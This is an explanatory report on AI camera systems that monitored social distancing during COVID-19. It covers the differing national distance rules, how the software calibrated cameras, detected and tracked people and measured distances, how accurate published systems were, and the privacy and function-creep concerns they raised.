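# AI monitoring of social distancing during COVID-19 and its privacy and surveillance costs

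## What was automated distance monitoring, and why did it appear in 2020?

Automated distance monitoring uses software to measure how far apart people are in camera images. It became a commercial product and a research topic in the spring of 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when nearly every government asked people to reduce infection by social distancing, which meant staying a set minimum distance apart, usually between one and two metres. Epidemiologists also use the term for school closures and bans on gatherings, but the cameras monitored only the distance rule. Companies, city authorities and researchers fed video, often from existing cameras, to programs that detected people, estimated the distances between them and marked every pair that stood too close. Some systems raised an alarm immediately, while others only produced a daily count.

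Automated distance monitoring raised questions about whether the systems measured distances correctly and helped against the virus, how much privacy people lost, and what the systems left behind once the emergency was over.

### One metre or two

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic on 11 March 2020. It advised people to stay at least one metre from others, but many governments chose a larger figure. Chai, El Mossadeq and colleagues (2023), in *Recommended distances for physical distancing during COVID-19 pandemics reveal cultural connections*, looked up the official advice of 197 countries and territories as it stood between 21 May and 15 June 2020. They found that 45% recommended one metre or three feet and 31% two metres or six feet, with most of the others in between. Nine countries, including Sweden, advised distancing but gave no figure. In South Africa, different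 official bodies recommended 1, 1.5 or 2 metres.

*Rapid review of public health guidance on physical distancing* (2020), by the Irish health agency HIQA, describes the guidance in ten countries as of 26 June. The World Economic Forum's *Why are governments giving out different advice in regards to COVID-19?* (2020) and ThePrint's *1m, 1.5m, 2m — the different levels of social distancing* cover several more countries.

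| Recommended distance | Who recommended it in spring and early summer 2020 |
|---|---|
| 1 m | WHO, China, Denmark (from May), France, Norway, Singapore |
| 1.5 m | Australia, Germany, Italy, Switzerland (from June) |
| 2 m or 6 feet | Canada, England, India, Northern Ireland, Scotland, United States |
| No figure | Sweden |
| No requirement | New Zealand, which had contained the virus by June |

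The recommended distances also changed. Denmark went from two metres to one in May, and Switzerland from 2 to 1.5 in June. In Britain, according to The Economist's *The science behind social-distancing measures*, business and some Conservative MPs were pressing for a shorter distance. By 24 June the guidance for England allowed one metre, with other precautions, in places such as pubs and hairdressers where two metres was not possible. There was little scientific basis for any of these numbers, and people installing a monitoring system could enter whichever distance they needed as a setting.

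The exceptions were harder to program into the software. Norway's rule did not apply within a person's "closest circle", and HIQA notes that the Norwegian guidance focused mainly on the distance between faces, so people standing back to back or in a queue were at less risk. A camera image does not show who lives with whom. In this report, "breach" therefore means any pair of people whom the software measures as closer than the set distance, such as a couple walking arm in arm, whether or not they have broken a rule.

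### Why not leave it to people, or to inspectors?

People are poor at judging how far apart they are standing. The clearest evidence comes from a later study in Brisbane, where the recommended distance was 1.5 metres. For *How Well Do We Do Social Distancing?*, Yamamoto and Nightingale (2023) asked 153 people between October 2021 and January 2023 to stand exactly that far from a researcher, then measured the gap toe to toe with a tape. The average was 1.44 metres, near the target, but individual distances ranged from 0.67 to 2.94 metres. Although participants were trying to get it right and had no crowd or other task to distract them, 61% stood too close.

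Other, weaker evidence points the same way. In a small experiment by the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy that applies behavioural research to policy, its staff and their households tended to underestimate two metres and slightly overestimate one. Givon-Benjio, Sokolover and colleagues (2024), in *Perception of interpersonal distance and social distancing before and during COVID-19 pandemic*, found that after the outbreak people perceived others as farther away than they really were, an error that could lead them to stand too close.

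Asking people whether they complied was no better. In British surveys from May 2020, up to 90% of respondents said they observed the two-metre rule "at all times". The Behavioural Insights Team compared this with data from 363 street sensors owned by VivaCity, a transport-data firm, which showed only about 54% of pedestrians strictly following the rule. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, since some pedestrians who were close together presumably shared a household. Still, the gap is wide enough to explain why anyone who wanted to know whether people were keeping their distance on a pavement or factory floor would want to measure it directly.

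The traditional way to check distancing was to send someone to look. But police officers can't judge distance perfectly, as the New Statesman pointed out, and there were too few inspectors. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is responsible for 130 million workers at more than eight million worksites. The U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2021) counted 13,010 OSHA inspections between 1 February and 26 October 2020, about one for every 600 worksites, though states with their own programmes carried out others. OSHA had done twice as many inspections in the same months of 2019, and complaints had since risen by 15%. To avoid spreading the virus, inspectors did most of their work by telephone, video call or email. About 4% of the 11,041 complaints and referrals about COVID-19 led to an inspection.

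Employers and shopkeepers could post their own guards, but several customers of video-analysis firms told Reuters they preferred software, in a report of 27 April carried by the insurance trade magazine Carrier Management (2020). The software could cost $1,000 or more a year for a handful of cameras, which was less than the cost of staff standing watch. Some guards had also ended up in clashes with people protesting against the rules. Software also produced a record, and companies told Reuters they wanted to be able to show insurers, regulators, workers and customers that they were enforcing safe practices. A vice president of a Chicago construction firm worried that the governor might shut down all the firm's projects if nobody behaved.

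One technology vendor told Reuters that, instead of automated distance monitoring, its retail clients preferred a much cruder box that counted people at the entrance and played a recorded reminder to keep six feet apart.

### What already existed

Working products appeared within weeks only because the parts, including the cameras, already existed. Samsel (2019), in *Study*, reported the research firm IHS Markit's estimate that the world had 770 million surveillance cameras at the end of 2019, about 54% of them in China, and would have more than a billion by 2021.

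In *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union nine months before the pandemic, Stanley (2019) pointed out that most stored video goes unwatched. He cited Justice Department experts who found that after 20 minutes in front of a monitor, most people's attention falls well below an acceptable level. Gathering video had become cheap, but analysing it still required people, who were expensive and easily distracted. Stanley expected software to take over that work. A camera whose images are analysed automatically by software is known in the industry as a smart camera (French regulators also say "augmented camera").

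Such a camera relies mainly on two standard techniques, person detection and tracking. Person detection finds each person in an image and draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around them. Tracking links those boxes from one video frame to the next, so that each person keeps one temporary number while in view. The number lets the software treat the figure at the left of one frame and the figure slightly further right in the next as the same person, without identifying them by name.

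By 2020 anyone could download good object-detection software for free. In April of that year, Bochkovskiy, Wang and Liao (2020) released the code for *YOLOv4*, a program that finds everyday objects, including people, in photographs and video. It processed about 65 images a second on a data-centre graphics card, roughly twice the frame rate of ordinary video, and its developers designed it to run in real time on a conventional gaming card too. They gave finding free parking spaces and warning drivers of collisions as example uses for detectors, and did not have an epidemic in mind.

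So the new application needed little new research. LandingAI, a Silicon Valley company, built its distance detector from a customer's existing security cameras and an open-source pedestrian detector. VivaCity's traffic sensors already recorded the paths of pedestrians and cyclists, so the firm only had to go back and count how many of those paths came within two metres of each other. Privacy International's *AI companies repurpose their software for workplace social distancing monitoring* recorded that Camio, an American company, adapted software it had designed to catch people slipping through a door behind somebody with a pass.

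The systems were easy to assemble, but nobody had tested them for this purpose. Detecting a person was routine by then, but judging from a single camera whether two people were six feet apart was not, at least outside a laboratory. Vinay Goel, who ran digital products at the property firm Jones Lang LaSalle, warned in the Reuters report carried by Carrier Management that most of the offerings were in "uncharted territory, without a proven track record". He expected false alarms and bugs. Retail consultants worried about a stream of alerts triggered by families walking down an aisle together.

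### Four things it is easy to confuse with distance monitoring

Several other technologies appeared in the same months, often from the same vendors, and press coverage tended to conflate them, though they record different things.

In the common design of a contact-tracing app, phones exchange codes by Bluetooth, and each keeps a list of the codes it has received. The app stores this record of encounters between devices for days so that when one owner tests positive, the others can receive a warning. In *Enabling and Emerging Technologies for Social Distancing*, an early survey of the field, Nguyen, Saputra and colleagues (2020) treat tracing infected people's contacts as a separate task from keeping people apart. A distance-monitoring camera needs no phone, but it cannot warn people afterwards because it keeps no list of who met whom.

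Fever cameras estimate the temperature of people passing by and flag those who seem too warm. One vendor quoted in RTInsights' *Businesses Outfit Cameras With AI To Prevent Coronavirus Spread* advertised 1,000 readings an hour. Each reading is about one person's body and does not depend on whether anyone else is nearby.

Mask detection is more closely related to distance monitoring. The software examines the head of each person it has found and records whether a mask covers the mouth and nose. Vendors often sold the two together because both could run on the same video. Camio's customers, for example, could search their footage for moments when people were both too close together and unmasked.

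Distance monitoring does not require face recognition, which identifies a person by comparing their face with a set of stored faces. LandingAI stated in its announcement that its system "does not recognize individuals". That statement describes the software, but the video may still show recognisable faces, and an operator who keeps the recording can later watch it or run another program on it.

European law defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and a picture can make someone identifiable even when no one has attached a name to it. VivaCity maintained that its sensors collected no personal data, but whether such assurances settled the matter was one of the main points in dispute.

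The other was function creep, the use of a system for purposes beyond its original one. Al Gidari, a privacy expert at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that the real fear was that the technology would outlast the health problem, and a shop that analysed its video for distancing today would use it to identify shoplifters tomorrow. Function creep had already happened in the opposite direction, since many of these cameras were installed to catch shoplifters and were used to monitor distancing only once the pandemic began.

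### March to August 2020

The whole development, from first measurements to first official warnings, took about three months.

- **11 March:** the WHO declares a pandemic.
- **24 March:** on the first day of the United Kingdom's lockdown, Traffic Technology Today reports that VivaCity has already measured the distances between pedestrians in Oxford.
- **15 April:** the University of Michigan's *Using computer vision to track social distancing* (2020) announces that Voxel51, a start-up from the university, is following distancing through live public street cameras.
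- **16 April:** LandingAI presents its workplace detector, and Synced, a technology news site, soon notes privacy objections under the founder's Twitter post.
- **April:** researchers at Newcastle University (2020) describe algorithms that measure the distances between pedestrians in public places, on the ground that compliance with the two-metre advice is otherwise hard to assess.
- **27 April:** Reuters reports that it has spoken with 16 video-analysis companies that have added pandemic features to their products.
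- **May:** the first academic papers appear, the survey by Nguyen and colleagues among them.
- **June:** France's data-protection authority warns against the spread of smart cameras.
- **By August:** companies are trying the technology in apartment buildings and universities, according to a CNN report of 28 July that Privacy International summarised, typically without public health officials having any say in the safety standards they apply.

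## How does a camera work out how far apart people are?

A gap of 50 pixels in an image can mean half a metre near the camera and two metres or more at the far end of the street, so the software first has to work out where on the ground each person is standing. In April 2020, LandingAI explained how its workplace detector did this in three steps, which it called calibration, detection and measurement. That August, Song (2020) released code for the engineering software MATLAB in *Social Distancing Monitoring System* and credited LandingAI with the idea. Researchers building their own systems that year either followed the same three steps or tried to avoid calibration.

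### Calibration

Suppose a camera hangs four metres above a level street and points straight ahead, and an object one metre wide and ten metres away takes up 100 pixels in its image. A gap of two metres between two people then has these sizes:

| Distance from the camera | Two people side by side | One person behind the other |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 200 pixels | 67 pixels |
| 20 m | 100 pixels | 18 pixels |
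| 40 m | 50 pixels | 5 pixels |

No single threshold in pixels fits all six cases. Ground-plane mapping gets rid of the problem by converting positions in the image into positions on a flat floor seen from directly above. If a point lies at (u, v) in the image, its place (x, y) on the floor is

x = (a·u + b·v + c) / (g·u + h·v + i)

y = (d·u + e·v + f) / (g·u + h·v + i)

The letters a to i stand for nine numbers that stay the same as long as the camera does not move. They form a 3 × 3 matrix called a homography. The division corrects for perspective because the denominator shrinks towards the horizon, which stretches the small gaps between distant people back to their real size.

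Multiplying all nine numbers by the same factor doesn't change the mapping from image to floor, so only eight need to be found. A point whose position is known both in the image and on the floor gives two equations, one for x and one for y. Four such points give the eight equations needed, provided no three of them lie on a line. LandingAI's operators therefore had to mark four points in the image and match them to the corners of a rectangle seen from above. They also had to set how many pixels in the top-down view equal six feet. LandingAI said the method was well known but "can be tricky to apply correctly", and it built a small tool so that people without technical training could do it.

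Someone still has to know the real size of the rectangle. In *A Vision-based Social Distancing and Critical Density Detection System for COVID-19*, Yang, Yurtsever and colleagues (2020) got this information differently for each of their three test videos. The matrix for a street in Oxford came with the footage. For Grand Central Terminal in New York, they took the distances from a floor plan. For a shopping mall they had neither, so they estimated the size of an object in the picture by comparing it with the width of people walking past. Any mistake here carries over into every later measurement. If the reference length is 10% too long, a pair standing 1.9 metres apart is measured at 2.09 metres and passes a two-metre rule.

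In *DeepSOCIAL*, Rezaei and Azarmi (2020) instead calculated the same matrix from the camera's height, angle and lens properties. This method works if somebody has recorded those details.

Both methods assume that everyone stands on the same flat surface. With the camera in the example, a person on a one-metre-high platform would seem a third farther away than they are. Stairs, ramps and raised loading bays cause similar errors.

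### Detection

LandingAI's pedestrian detector was a Faster R-CNN. Many research systems used a version of YOLO, the family that includes YOLOv4. Both are neural networks that programmers train on large numbers of photographs where someone has drawn a box around each object.

The original version of YOLO, described in *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), resizes each image to 448 × 448 pixels and divides it into a grid of 7 × 7 cells. In a single pass, the network outputs two boxes for every cell, 98 in all. Each box has a position, width, height and confidence score, which combines the chance that the box contains an object with how well the box is likely to fit it. For each cell, the network also estimates the probability that an object there is a person rather than, say, a bicycle. The software multiplies this probability by each box's confidence score to get a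 score for "a person in this box", and discards boxes that score too low.

This design was fast, processing 45 images a second on a graphics card of the time. But the network could predict only two boxes and one kind of object per cell, and Redmon and colleagues found that it had trouble detecting small objects in groups, such as flocks of birds. A distant crowd poses much the same difficulty, which later versions reduced. Rezaei and Azarmi based their detector on YOLOv4, which detects objects at three scales, and allowed for up to three people in each cell. They trained it on about 3.7 million labelled examples of people, and added body parts such as legs so it would recognise someone half hidden or cut off by the edge of the picture.

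Ren, He and colleagues (2015) described a two-stage detector in *Faster R-CNN*. The first network proposes regions likely to contain an object and scores each one, and the second classifies what is in them. The extra stage makes Faster R-CNN slower. In *Monitoring COVID-19 social distancing with person detection and tracking*, Punn, Sonbhadra and colleagues (2020) ran both types of detector on the same graphics card. Faster R-CNN processed three images a second, and the third version of YOLO processed 23. At the slower rate, someone walking at 1.4 metres a second covers almost half a metre between images, which makes individuals harder to follow but matters little for a daily count of breaches. Rezaei and Azarmi ruled out anything below ten images a second, and estimated that one gaming computer running their own detector could handle up to ten cameras.

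Both types of detector tend to put several boxes around the same person, so software that counted every box would record one person as several people with almost no distance between them. Programmers remove the duplicates with a procedure called non-maximum suppression. It measures the overlap between two boxes as the area they share divided by the total area they cover, which is 0 for boxes that do not touch and 1 for identical ones. The software keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set limit, then repeats this with the remaining boxes. Punn and colleagues set the limit at 0.7 for both YOLO and Faster R-CNN.

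This clean-up can make the system miss people standing close together, who are the ones it most needs to tell apart. If one adult stands 20 metres from the camera in the example and another stands a metre directly behind, both 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide, their boxes overlap by about 0.8. The software treats the second person's box as a duplicate and deletes it, so the system misses the breach.

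LandingAI also filtered its boxes with simple common-sense rules, such as that people are taller than they are wide. This rule works for people who are standing, but not always for someone bending over.

### From a box to a distance in metres

A box covers a person's whole body, but the ground-plane mapping is only correct for points on the floor. LandingAI, Yang and colleagues, and Rezaei and Azarmi all used the midpoint of the box's lower edge, roughly where the feet are, to mark each person's position.

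Using the centre of the box instead of its lower edge makes people seem farther apart than they are. The centre lies at about waist height, but the mapping treats it as a point on the ground, so it places the person behind where they are standing, at the spot where the line of sight through their waist would hit the floor. With the camera at four metres and the waist at 85 centimetres, someone ten metres away is placed at 12.7 metres. All distances between people of equal height grow by the same 27%, so a pair 1.6 metres apart passes a two-metre rule. Yang and colleagues (2021) tried both points on the Oxford video for the final version of their paper, and the average distance to the nearest person was off by 0.59 metres with the lower edge and by 1.42 metres with the centre.

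The same thing happens to the lower edge if a shop counter or another pedestrian hides the feet, because the box may then end at the waist. To avoid this, Aghaei, Bustreo and colleagues (2020), in *Single Image Human Proxemics Estimation for Visual Social Distancing*, accepted a person only if their software detected at least one foot. Mounting the camera higher also helps. From 40 metres up, mistaking the waist for the feet would add only about 2% to each distance. Ghasemi, Yang and colleagues, in *Video-based Social Distancing*, built one system for street-level cameras at Columbia University's test site and another for bird's-eye cameras, though they built the second to protect pedestrians' privacy.

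Even accurate bounding boxes give only rough positions for people far from the camera. In the example, placing the feet one pixel too high or too low shifts the estimated position of a person ten metres away by 2.5 centimetres, and that of a person 40 metres away by 40 centimetres.

The software then calculates the straight-line distance between every two people in view, using their positions on the floor. For 20 people, that makes 190 pairs. Rezaei and Azarmi's map of the Oxford street had a scale of 10 pixels to 98 centimetres. If two people are 12 pixels apart along one axis of the map and 9 along the other, the distance between them is √(12² + 9²) = 15 pixels, or 1.47 metres.

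This pair breaches the two-metre rule that Rezaei and Azarmi applied, which they rounded to 20 pixels, but not France's one-metre rule. The two people are also three centimetres too close for Germany's 1.5-metre rule, but moving one of them one pixel farther away, to 13 and 9, would put them 1.55 metres apart, and they would comply.

LandingAI's software coloured people red if they were too close together, drew a line between them and could issue an alert. Rezaei and Azarmi's system drew circles on the ground in the image, green for people at a safe distance and red for the others.

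### Following people from one frame to the next

Calibration, detection and measurement are enough to judge a single image, but working out how long a breach lasted also requires tracking people from frame to frame. Without tracking, a count of frames with a breach can't distinguish two people who chat for ten minutes from 600 different pairs who pass each other for one second each. In video running at 25 frames a second, both cases produce 15,000 such frames.

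Rezaei and Azarmi used a tracker called SORT, short for *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* (2016), which combines two much older techniques. The first, the Kalman filter of 1960, predicts where each person's box will be in the next frame. SORT stores each box's position, size and shape, along with how fast the position and size are changing, and assumes that people move at a steady speed. If the centre of a box is at pixel 200 and has been moving five pixels per frame, the filter predicts 205 for the next frame. If the detector then finds the person at 209, the filter estimates a position between the two, based on how uncertain the prediction and the measurement are.

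The second technique, the Hungarian method of 1955, matches each new box to a person. SORT calculates how much each predicted box overlaps each detected one and picks the set of pairs with the highest total overlap. Suppose Anna's predicted box overlaps the first detection by 0.8 and the second by 0.7, while Ben's overlaps them by 0.7 and 0.4. If Anna gets her best match, the first detection, Ben gets the second and the total is 1.2. Swapping them raises the total to 1.4, so SORT gives Anna the second detection and Ben the first.

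A box that matches no tracked person starts a new track, which the tracker confirms only after matching it to boxes in the following frames. In the published tests, a track ended when the detector missed the person for more than one frame, so somebody who walked behind a van got a new number when they reappeared. The tracker's designers accepted this in return for speed, and SORT could process 260 frames a second on one core of an ordinary processor.

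DeepSORT, which Punn and colleagues used, can pick people up again after longer gaps. *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking with a Deep Association Metric* (Wojke, Bewley and Paulus, 2017) adds a second neural network, trained on more than 1.1 million images of 1,261 pedestrians. This network turns the picture inside each box into 128 numbers describing what the person looks like, and pictures of the same person should give similar numbers. The tracker keeps up to 100 of these descriptions for each track and compares new boxes with them, using predicted movement to rule out impossible matches. In the paper's tests, a lost track stayed open for 30 frames. Across seven test videos, people's ID numbers changed by mistake 781 times, compared with 1,423 times with SORT. DeepSORT relies on a description of each person's appearance that is meant to tell them apart from everyone else, though it uses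 no names or stored face records.

With the longer memory, false detections rose from 8,698 to 12,852. Wojke and colleagues saw that most came from fixed parts of the scene that the detector occasionally mistook for a person. The tracker tended to turn these into steady, motionless tracks. A distance monitor that tracked a lamp post as a person would record a violation each time someone walked close to it.

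Tracking can also make the measurements steadier. The lower edge of the box around a person shifts slightly from frame to frame, so a pair standing near the distance threshold can be counted as too close in one frame and far enough apart in the next. In *A Social Distance Estimation and Crowd Monitoring System for Surveillance Cameras*, adding smoothing and tracking reduced the relative error in people's positions by up to 38%.

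### Couples and heat maps

Once each person has a number, the software can guess who belongs together. Some health authorities advised Rezaei and Azarmi to apply the distance rule to every individual, while others said that couples and families could walk side by side, so the researchers made this grouping optional. If two people stay less than one metre apart for more than five seconds while moving along the same path, the software marks them as a couple in yellow and stops counting them as a breach. If a third person comes too close to either of them, it marks all three in red.

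This removes many false alarms, but closeness and time spent together also make an encounter risky. Two strangers moving forward in a queue, or two colleagues talking as they walk down a corridor, can meet the same test. With the option on, the software may report a stranger who brushes past someone for a second but leave out two people who spend ten minutes face to face.

Rezaei and Azarmi also used the tracks to draw heat maps of where people walked, stood and came too close. The software lays a grid over the scene. In every frame, it adds two points to each person's cell and one point to each of the four adjacent cells, so totals grow fastest where people linger. A second grid records breaches, with separate weights for breaches, couples and people passing through. On the Oxford street, the pavements had higher values than the middle of the road, and two spots turned red because somebody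 had stood still there. The researchers tried a version for well-ventilated places in which the values fall while a spot is empty.

Rezaei and Azarmi presented these as maps of infection risk and suggested using them to redesign a space or restrict access to parts of it, but they used no infection data to make them. They left the choice of weights to health researchers, calling it outside the scope of their work. They also scaled each map's colours from its lowest value to its highest, so the busiest spot always gets the most alarming colour, even in a nearly empty street. The maps can therefore show where people gather in a particular place, but not whether one day was more dangerous than another.

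### Systems without a floor map

Some developers skipped the calibration. *Developing a real-time social distancing detection system based on YOLOv4-tiny* mentions systems that compared the distance between two people in the image with a fixed number of pixels. This method fails for the reasons in the table above.

Punn and colleagues published one of the first academic systems, in May 2020, and tried to account for depth without mapping the floor. They describe each person by three numbers. Two are the coordinates of the centre of the box, and the third is an estimate of depth, calculated from the box's width w and height h in pixels:

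d = (2 × 3.14 × 180) / (w + 360·h) × 1000 + 3

The software then calculates the straight-line distance between people in these three dimensions and compares it with a threshold that ranges from 90 to 170 pixels, depending on where the person is in the picture.

The formula gives distant people a larger d, but the differences are tiny compared with the threshold. A box 80 pixels wide and 200 high gives a depth of 18.7, and the box of someone twice as far away, 40 by 100, gives 34.4. If the centres of the two boxes are 80 pixels apart in the image, including the depth raises the result from 80 to 81.5. In practice, nearly all of the correction for perspective has to come from the varying threshold, which Punn and colleagues arrived at by "extensive trials" on their footage. They acknowledge that the approach is highly sensitive to the camera's position. It doesn't give a distance in metres,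 so nobody could switch it from a two-metre rule to a one-metre rule by changing one setting.

They also proposed a "violation index" to sum up how well a crowd was keeping its distance. The software groups people who are too close to each other, then divides the number of people in groups by the number of groups. For example, seven people in three groups give an index of 2.33.

That figure is the average size of a group, which is a poor guide to how many people are ignoring the rule. One pair in an otherwise well-spaced square scores 2, and so do twenty pairs. Three friends standing together score 3, which makes them look worse than the 40 people in those pairs. Punn and colleagues suggest multiplying the index by the number of groups to estimate the total number of violations, but this only gives the number of people in groups. Dividing that number by the number of people in view would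 have given a better index.

In *SD-Measure*, Gupta, Kapil and colleagues (2020) calculate distances in metres from the width of people's bodies. They estimate a typical person's width from elbow to elbow, based on the average waist size in the local population, and calibrate the camera with one person whose distance they know or guess. The software then treats anyone whose box is half as wide as that person's as twice as far away. It works out how far each of two people is from the camera, converts the sideways gap between them into metres and combines these measurements using Pythagoras' theorem. The method misjudges distance when people turn, because they look narrower from the side. Someone who measures 50 centimetres across from the front and 30 from the side would seem to move from 10 metres away to almost 17 by turning sideways.

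Aghaei and colleagues wanted a more dependable way to judge scale. Their software finds body joints instead of drawing a box around each person, partly because a box gives a misleading height for someone who is sitting or cycling. Of the body parts they tested, the torso worked best. An operator still has to describe the floor, but only by adjusting two ratios by eye until a rectangle drawn over the image seems to lie flat on the ground. The software then draws a disc around each person, sized by the length of their torso in the image, and reports a breach where two discs overlap. The scale therefore has to be right only where two people are close to each other, not across the whole scene. A child's short torso would produce too small a disc. Even so, the method suits places where nobody can go and measure the floor, and the researchers reported that it was running around the clock at one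 real site.

### From distances to a limit on numbers

Besides reporting breaches as they happened, Yang and colleagues also asked how many people a place could hold before breaches became likely, so that staff could stop letting people in. They called this limit the critical social density.

For each frame, the researchers counted the people in view, divided by the floor area to get the density, and counted the breaches of a two-metre rule. Fuller frames had more breaches, and the researchers fitted a straight line to the data. They then calculated a 95% prediction interval for the density at zero breaches, which is the range in which 19 out of 20 frames without a breach should fall. The lower end of this range is the critical density. This calculation needs a line that predicts density from breaches. They wrote the equation that way in 2021, but in 2020 they had written it as if it predicted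 breaches from density.

They defined density as people divided by floor area and worked in metres, so their results are in people per square metre. Dividing one by each figure gives the floor space per person:

| Place | Critical density, 2020 | Space per person | Critical density, 2021 | Space per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford street | 0.0104 | 96 m² | 0.0088 | 114 m² |
| Shopping mall | 0.0123 | 81 m² | 0.0123 | 81 m² |
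| Grand Central Terminal | 0.0314 | 32 m² | 0.0305 | 33 m² |

People packed as tightly as a two-metre rule permits would each need about 3.5 square metres. The 2020 limits give each person between nine and 28 times as much, mainly because real pedestrians bunch up and walk together. The limit for the station allows three times as many people per square metre as the one for the Oxford street, so a manager could not safely use a figure from another site. Yang and colleagues nevertheless called the three results similar and took this as support for the method.

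A more basic problem is that the calculation does not support the claim that staying below the limit keeps the chance of a breach near zero. It shows that frames without breaches are rarely as empty as the critical density, not how often frames that empty have breaches. The videos provide little evidence on this, since by the researchers' own account they contain almost no frames below the limit. Even if people were scattered at random across the station floor at the 2020 limit, about one in three would have somebody within two metres. Couples also count as breaches at any density, because Yang and colleagues made no allowance for groups.

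Their formula for breaches also counts every pair twice, once from each person's side, so three people standing close together produce six breaches instead of three. This inflates the published counts but does not change the critical density, because halving all the breach counts would make the line twice as steep without moving the point where breaches are zero.

### Measuring depth directly

Much of this effort goes into estimating depth, which a single camera does not record but other sensors can measure. A stereo camera has two lenses a known distance apart, and the nearer an object is, the more its position differs between the two images. Lidar sends out pulses of laser light and times the reflections. Yang and colleagues cite a distance-monitoring system of each kind from the first half of 2020, and Amazon put a depth sensor into the unit it built for its warehouses. With depth measured,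 the software doesn't have to assume a flat floor or guess the length of a torso. But somebody has to buy and install the sensors, and Rezaei and Azarmi rejected stereo vision for that reason. They wanted a system that would run in any public place with a basic security camera.

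## How accurate were the systems, and whose images were they tested on?

An alarm about two people standing too close is justified only if the software detected both people and measured the distance between them correctly, and if there was good reason to treat that distance as a problem. Researchers published many accuracy figures for detecting people, few for measuring distances and hardly any for judging whether a short distance mattered. Many of their results come from the same five-minute video of a shopping street in Oxford.

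### Finding people

Two numbers describe how well a detector works. Precision is the share of its detections that are correct, and recall is the share of the people present whom it detects. Improving one usually lowers the other. Somebody has to choose the minimum confidence score for a detection to count. With a lower minimum, the software finds more people but also mistakes more objects, such as lamp posts, for people.

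Average precision summarizes the results over all possible limits. Suppose a picture shows five people and the detector draws five boxes. Ranked from most to least confident, the first three boxes contain people, the fourth a lamp post and the fifth a person. At each box that contains a person, the tester records the precision so far, which gives 1, 1, 1 and 4/5. The fifth person, whom the detector missed, counts as 0. The average of these five numbers is 0.76. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the mean of the average precisions for all the kinds of object the detector looks for, in this case only people.

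Punn and colleagues collected 800 photographs of people from a public image library. They trained three detectors on 80% of the photographs and tested them on the other 160, plus frames from the Oxford video. Rezaei and Azarmi tested their own detector, DeepSOCIAL, on the Oxford video and compared it with the same three. The first two columns of figures are Punn and colleagues' results, and the last three are Rezaei and Azarmi's. Like YOLO, SSD is a detector that needs only one pass over the image.

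| Detector | mAP | Images per second | Precision | Recall | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.969 | 3 | 96.9% | 83.0% | 3 |
| YOLO, version 3 | 0.846 | 23 | 84.6% | 68.2% | 23 |
| SSD | 0.691 | 10 | 69.1% | 60.5% | 10 |
| DeepSOCIAL | – | – | 99.8% | 97.6% | 24.1 |

Punn and colleagues chose YOLO as the best compromise between accuracy and speed. Their comparison may be unfair to SSD, which they trained for 35 minutes, compared with two hours and 40 minutes for Faster R-CNN.

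For all three older detectors in this table, Rezaei and Azarmi's precision equals Punn and colleagues' mAP to the last digit, and the speeds are the same too. This is odd because precision and mAP are different measures, the two teams used different training and test images, and Rezaei and Azarmi state that they ran every test on their own computer, which had a newer and faster graphics card. They do not explain the match. Without an explanation, the table is poor evidence of how far DeepSOCIAL outperformed the other detectors, although DeepSOCIAL's own scores may still be right.

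If they are, DeepSOCIAL was very good at finding people in that street. The video contains about 150,000 appearances of a person over 7,530 frames, so a recall of 97.6% means missing someone roughly once every two frames. A distance monitor has to find both people in a pair. If misses were random, DeepSOCIAL would find both 95% of the time, and YOLO, at the recall given for it, would find both 47% of the time. But misses are not random, because a person standing close behind another is the most likely to be missed. Rezaei and Azarmi also warn that extreme lighting and lens distortion might affect their detector, and they had no suitable footage to test either.

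A high score for finding people is also weak evidence that a system located their feet accurately. The video's original description, preserved in Academic Torrents' *Oxford Town Centre Dataset*, says its makers estimated the full-body boxes from people's heads, using the camera's calibration and approximate human dimensions. They warned that these boxes "may be inaccurate". In their own tests, they counted a body as found if the detected box overlapped the labelled one by at least 50%. A box that stopped at the waist would pass, but it would place the person well behind where they were standing.

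Rezaei and Azarmi also noticed that the labels leave out some people who are only partly in view. Detecting such a person would ordinarily count as a false positive and lower the detector's precision, so the 99.8% score against those labels is hard to interpret.

### Measuring distance

Rezaei and Azarmi criticised Punn and colleagues for not discussing whether their distance measurements were valid, a fair complaint about a system that used a threshold in pixels. But Rezaei and Azarmi did not compare their own distances with measured ones either. They could not have done so with the Oxford video, because nobody had recorded where the pedestrians stood.

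Aghaei and colleagues tested how well their system recognised breaches in the Oxford video and in recordings from a laboratory and from outside the main building of ETH, a university in Zurich. Ten volunteers adjusted the system's two ratios by eye, and the researchers then checked how well it detected pairs of people less than two metres apart. They used the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of breaches detected). The average was 0.77 for the Oxford street, 0.74 for the laboratory and 0.79 for Zurich. If precision and recall are equal, a score of 0.77 means that nearly one alarm in four is false and the system misses nearly one breach in four.

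The results varied with the camera, and the average score for one of the seven cameras in Zurich was only 0.63. Testing many settings against the correct answers to find the best ratios raised the Oxford score to 0.81, but a shop manager installing the system would not have those answers.

Even these middling scores are somewhat inflated. Aghaei and colleagues left out everyone their body detector missed so they could judge the distance measurement separately. This is reasonable in research, but a customer's results would include those misses. The "true" distances were also calculated from the images and the cameras' calibration, not measured with a tape measure.

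In *Automatic Social Distance Estimation From Images*, Seker, Männistö and colleagues (2021) criticised all three sets of recordings for this reason. They also objected to judging a system only by whether it correctly decides if people are too close. If two people are 1.9 metres apart and the software estimates 0.1 metres, the estimate is off by almost 95%, but a test based on a two-metre rule counts it as correct.

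To get real measurements, Seker and colleagues placed five volunteers at known positions at Tampere University in Finland, using the tiles on the ground to measure distances. A photojournalist took 96 pictures of the volunteers in December 2020 and January 2021. They stood in the outdoor pictures and sat in the indoor ones. The researchers published the pictures and positions as the KORTE benchmark, which others could use to compare their software.

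Their own software found 92% of the people, and its estimates of the distances between them were off by 28.9% on average. For two people standing two metres apart, an error of that size would be 0.58 metres, giving a measurement of 1.42 or 2.58 metres.

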